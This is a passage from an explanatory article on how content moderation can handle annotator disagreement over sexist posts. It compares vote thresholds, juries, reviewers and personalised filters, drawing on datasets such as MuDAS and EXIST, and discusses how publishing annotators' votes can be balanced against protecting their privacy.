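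People from the same country also disagree about what is sexist. On the Moroccan test comments in MuDAS, GPT-5.6 Terra's labels matched those of two annotators 83–85% of the time, but matched the third's only 73% of the time. The first two each called about 54% of the comments sexist, while the third called 35% sexist. A platform that used the model to represent "the Moroccan view" would mostly be following the two stricter annotators.

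Ignoring group membership is also a problem, because the largest group can then outvote a smaller one on posts that mainly affect the smaller one. Fleisig and colleagues suggest using predicted ratings to decide when to ask more members of the targeted group, but warn against using predictions instead of asking them.

### Removing or keeping a post

A platform can't leave a post partly up in proportion to the votes. The table applies several possible rules to the two posts.

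| Rule | "Women need to be protected" | The hijab comment |
|---|---|---|
| Remove if over half object | Keep | Keep |
| Remove if over a quarter object | Remove | Keep, going by the local votes |
| Ask a jury of women, remove if over a third object | Remove | Unclear, as only one local woman voted |
| Ask one reviewer, with no written rule | 30% chance of removal | Depends on the reviewer |
| Apply a policy against benevolent sexism | Remove | Depends on whether it covers religious duties |

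A vote-share threshold is easy to publish and can reflect the relative harm of wrongly removing a comment and wrongly leaving one up, but small changes to it can have large effects. Requiring all three annotators to vote "sexist" would remove 24% of the MuDAS comments, requiring two would remove 42%, and requiring one would remove 58%. The researchers examined 19 comments that made derogatory generalisations about women but had a "not sexist" majority. The one-vote rule would remove 14 of them, along with every other comment that even one annotator considered sexist.

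For new posts, a platform must rely on a model's estimate of the vote share. The share of annotators who call a post sexist may also differ from the share who want it removed, so the platform should base its threshold on the question they answered.

Choosing a jury makes it explicit whose views count. But Fleisig and colleagues point out that the person choosing may misidentify the group a post targets, or pick people likely to agree with them. Publishing the jury's make-up and the reason for it would let users challenge the choice.

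Human reviewers can consider context and ask for advice, but on MuDAS, current models are only slightly better than simple baselines at finding the contested posts to send them. When opinion on a post is evenly divided, one reviewer without detailed guidelines is no better than a coin toss, so reviewers also need a written policy.

Fleisig and colleagues propose sending a post to reviewers when the targeted group's predicted rating differs from the majority's. This could catch posts that a mostly male panel unanimously labels not sexist, which a search for split votes would miss.

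**Different rules by community.** A religious forum and a workplace network could reasonably treat the hijab comment differently. National borders are a poor basis for such rules, though, because most of the disagreement that Lee and colleagues found between countries would also appear within each one. Local rules can also leave dissenting members with little protection, since a woman who objects to her forum's dress rules may be outvoted every time.

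Personalised moderation adapts to each user. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (2026) treats every annotation of hate speech as a valid expression of one person's perspective. A personal filter can hide a compliment from a woman who finds it sexist, but her colleagues will still see it, and it may affect how they treat her. Fleisig and colleagues (2024) argue that personalisation replaces the question of what to allow with the question of when people should get different answers.

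A platform can combine these methods by applying a written policy and using disagreement to find gaps in it. If local annotators repeatedly accept religious comments that a model flags as sexist, the platform should ask more people from the community, especially women, to judge the comments, and then state in the policy how to treat them.

### Publishing votes and protecting annotators

Readers can check whose judgement a dataset reflects only if its makers publish the individual votes and describe how they obtained them. Basile and colleagues recommend reporting the number of annotators, their expertise and pay, the instructions, the level of agreement and the aggregation method. Fleisig and colleagues add to this list how the researchers selected annotators, how many items each person labelled, and which annotators or data the researchers removed. If removals aren't reported, readers can't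 tell whether a quality check also excluded people who sincerely disagreed.

Researchers can also record uncertainty with an "unsure" option or a confidence rating, which would distinguish an annotator who is sure a compliment isn't sexist from one who can't decide.

Detailed descriptions make annotators easier to identify. Suppose a dataset lists only one Kenyan woman over 46 with a doctorate. Anyone who knows that she took part could find all her votes, even without her name. Those votes may reveal her opinions on feminism or religion, which could put her at risk in some countries.

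Removing rare combinations of traits reduces this risk. In the EXIST training data, fewer than three people on average share a full set of traits. Publishing only gender and age band would leave six groups of about 120 people each. Researchers could still compare women with men, but they could not compare countries.

Fleisig and colleagues (2023) found that asking annotators fewer questions about themselves need not make predictions worse. A model given only people's race, social media use and opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem predicted individual ratings as well as one given full demographic information (both had an average error of 0.79). On average, 31 people shared each combination of these three answers, but the standard deviation was 142, so some combinations were probably still rare.

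Another option is to publish how many women and how many men chose each label for each post, without linking one person's votes across posts. Researchers could then look for gender gaps, but they couldn't measure how strict each annotator was or train a model of each one. For that, they could request the linked votes under an agreement not to identify anyone. MuDAS is available only on request and for research, which limits who can see the data but doesn't make the annotators harder to recognise. Each panel has one woman, so a list of votes by gender and dialect would reveal every label she gave.
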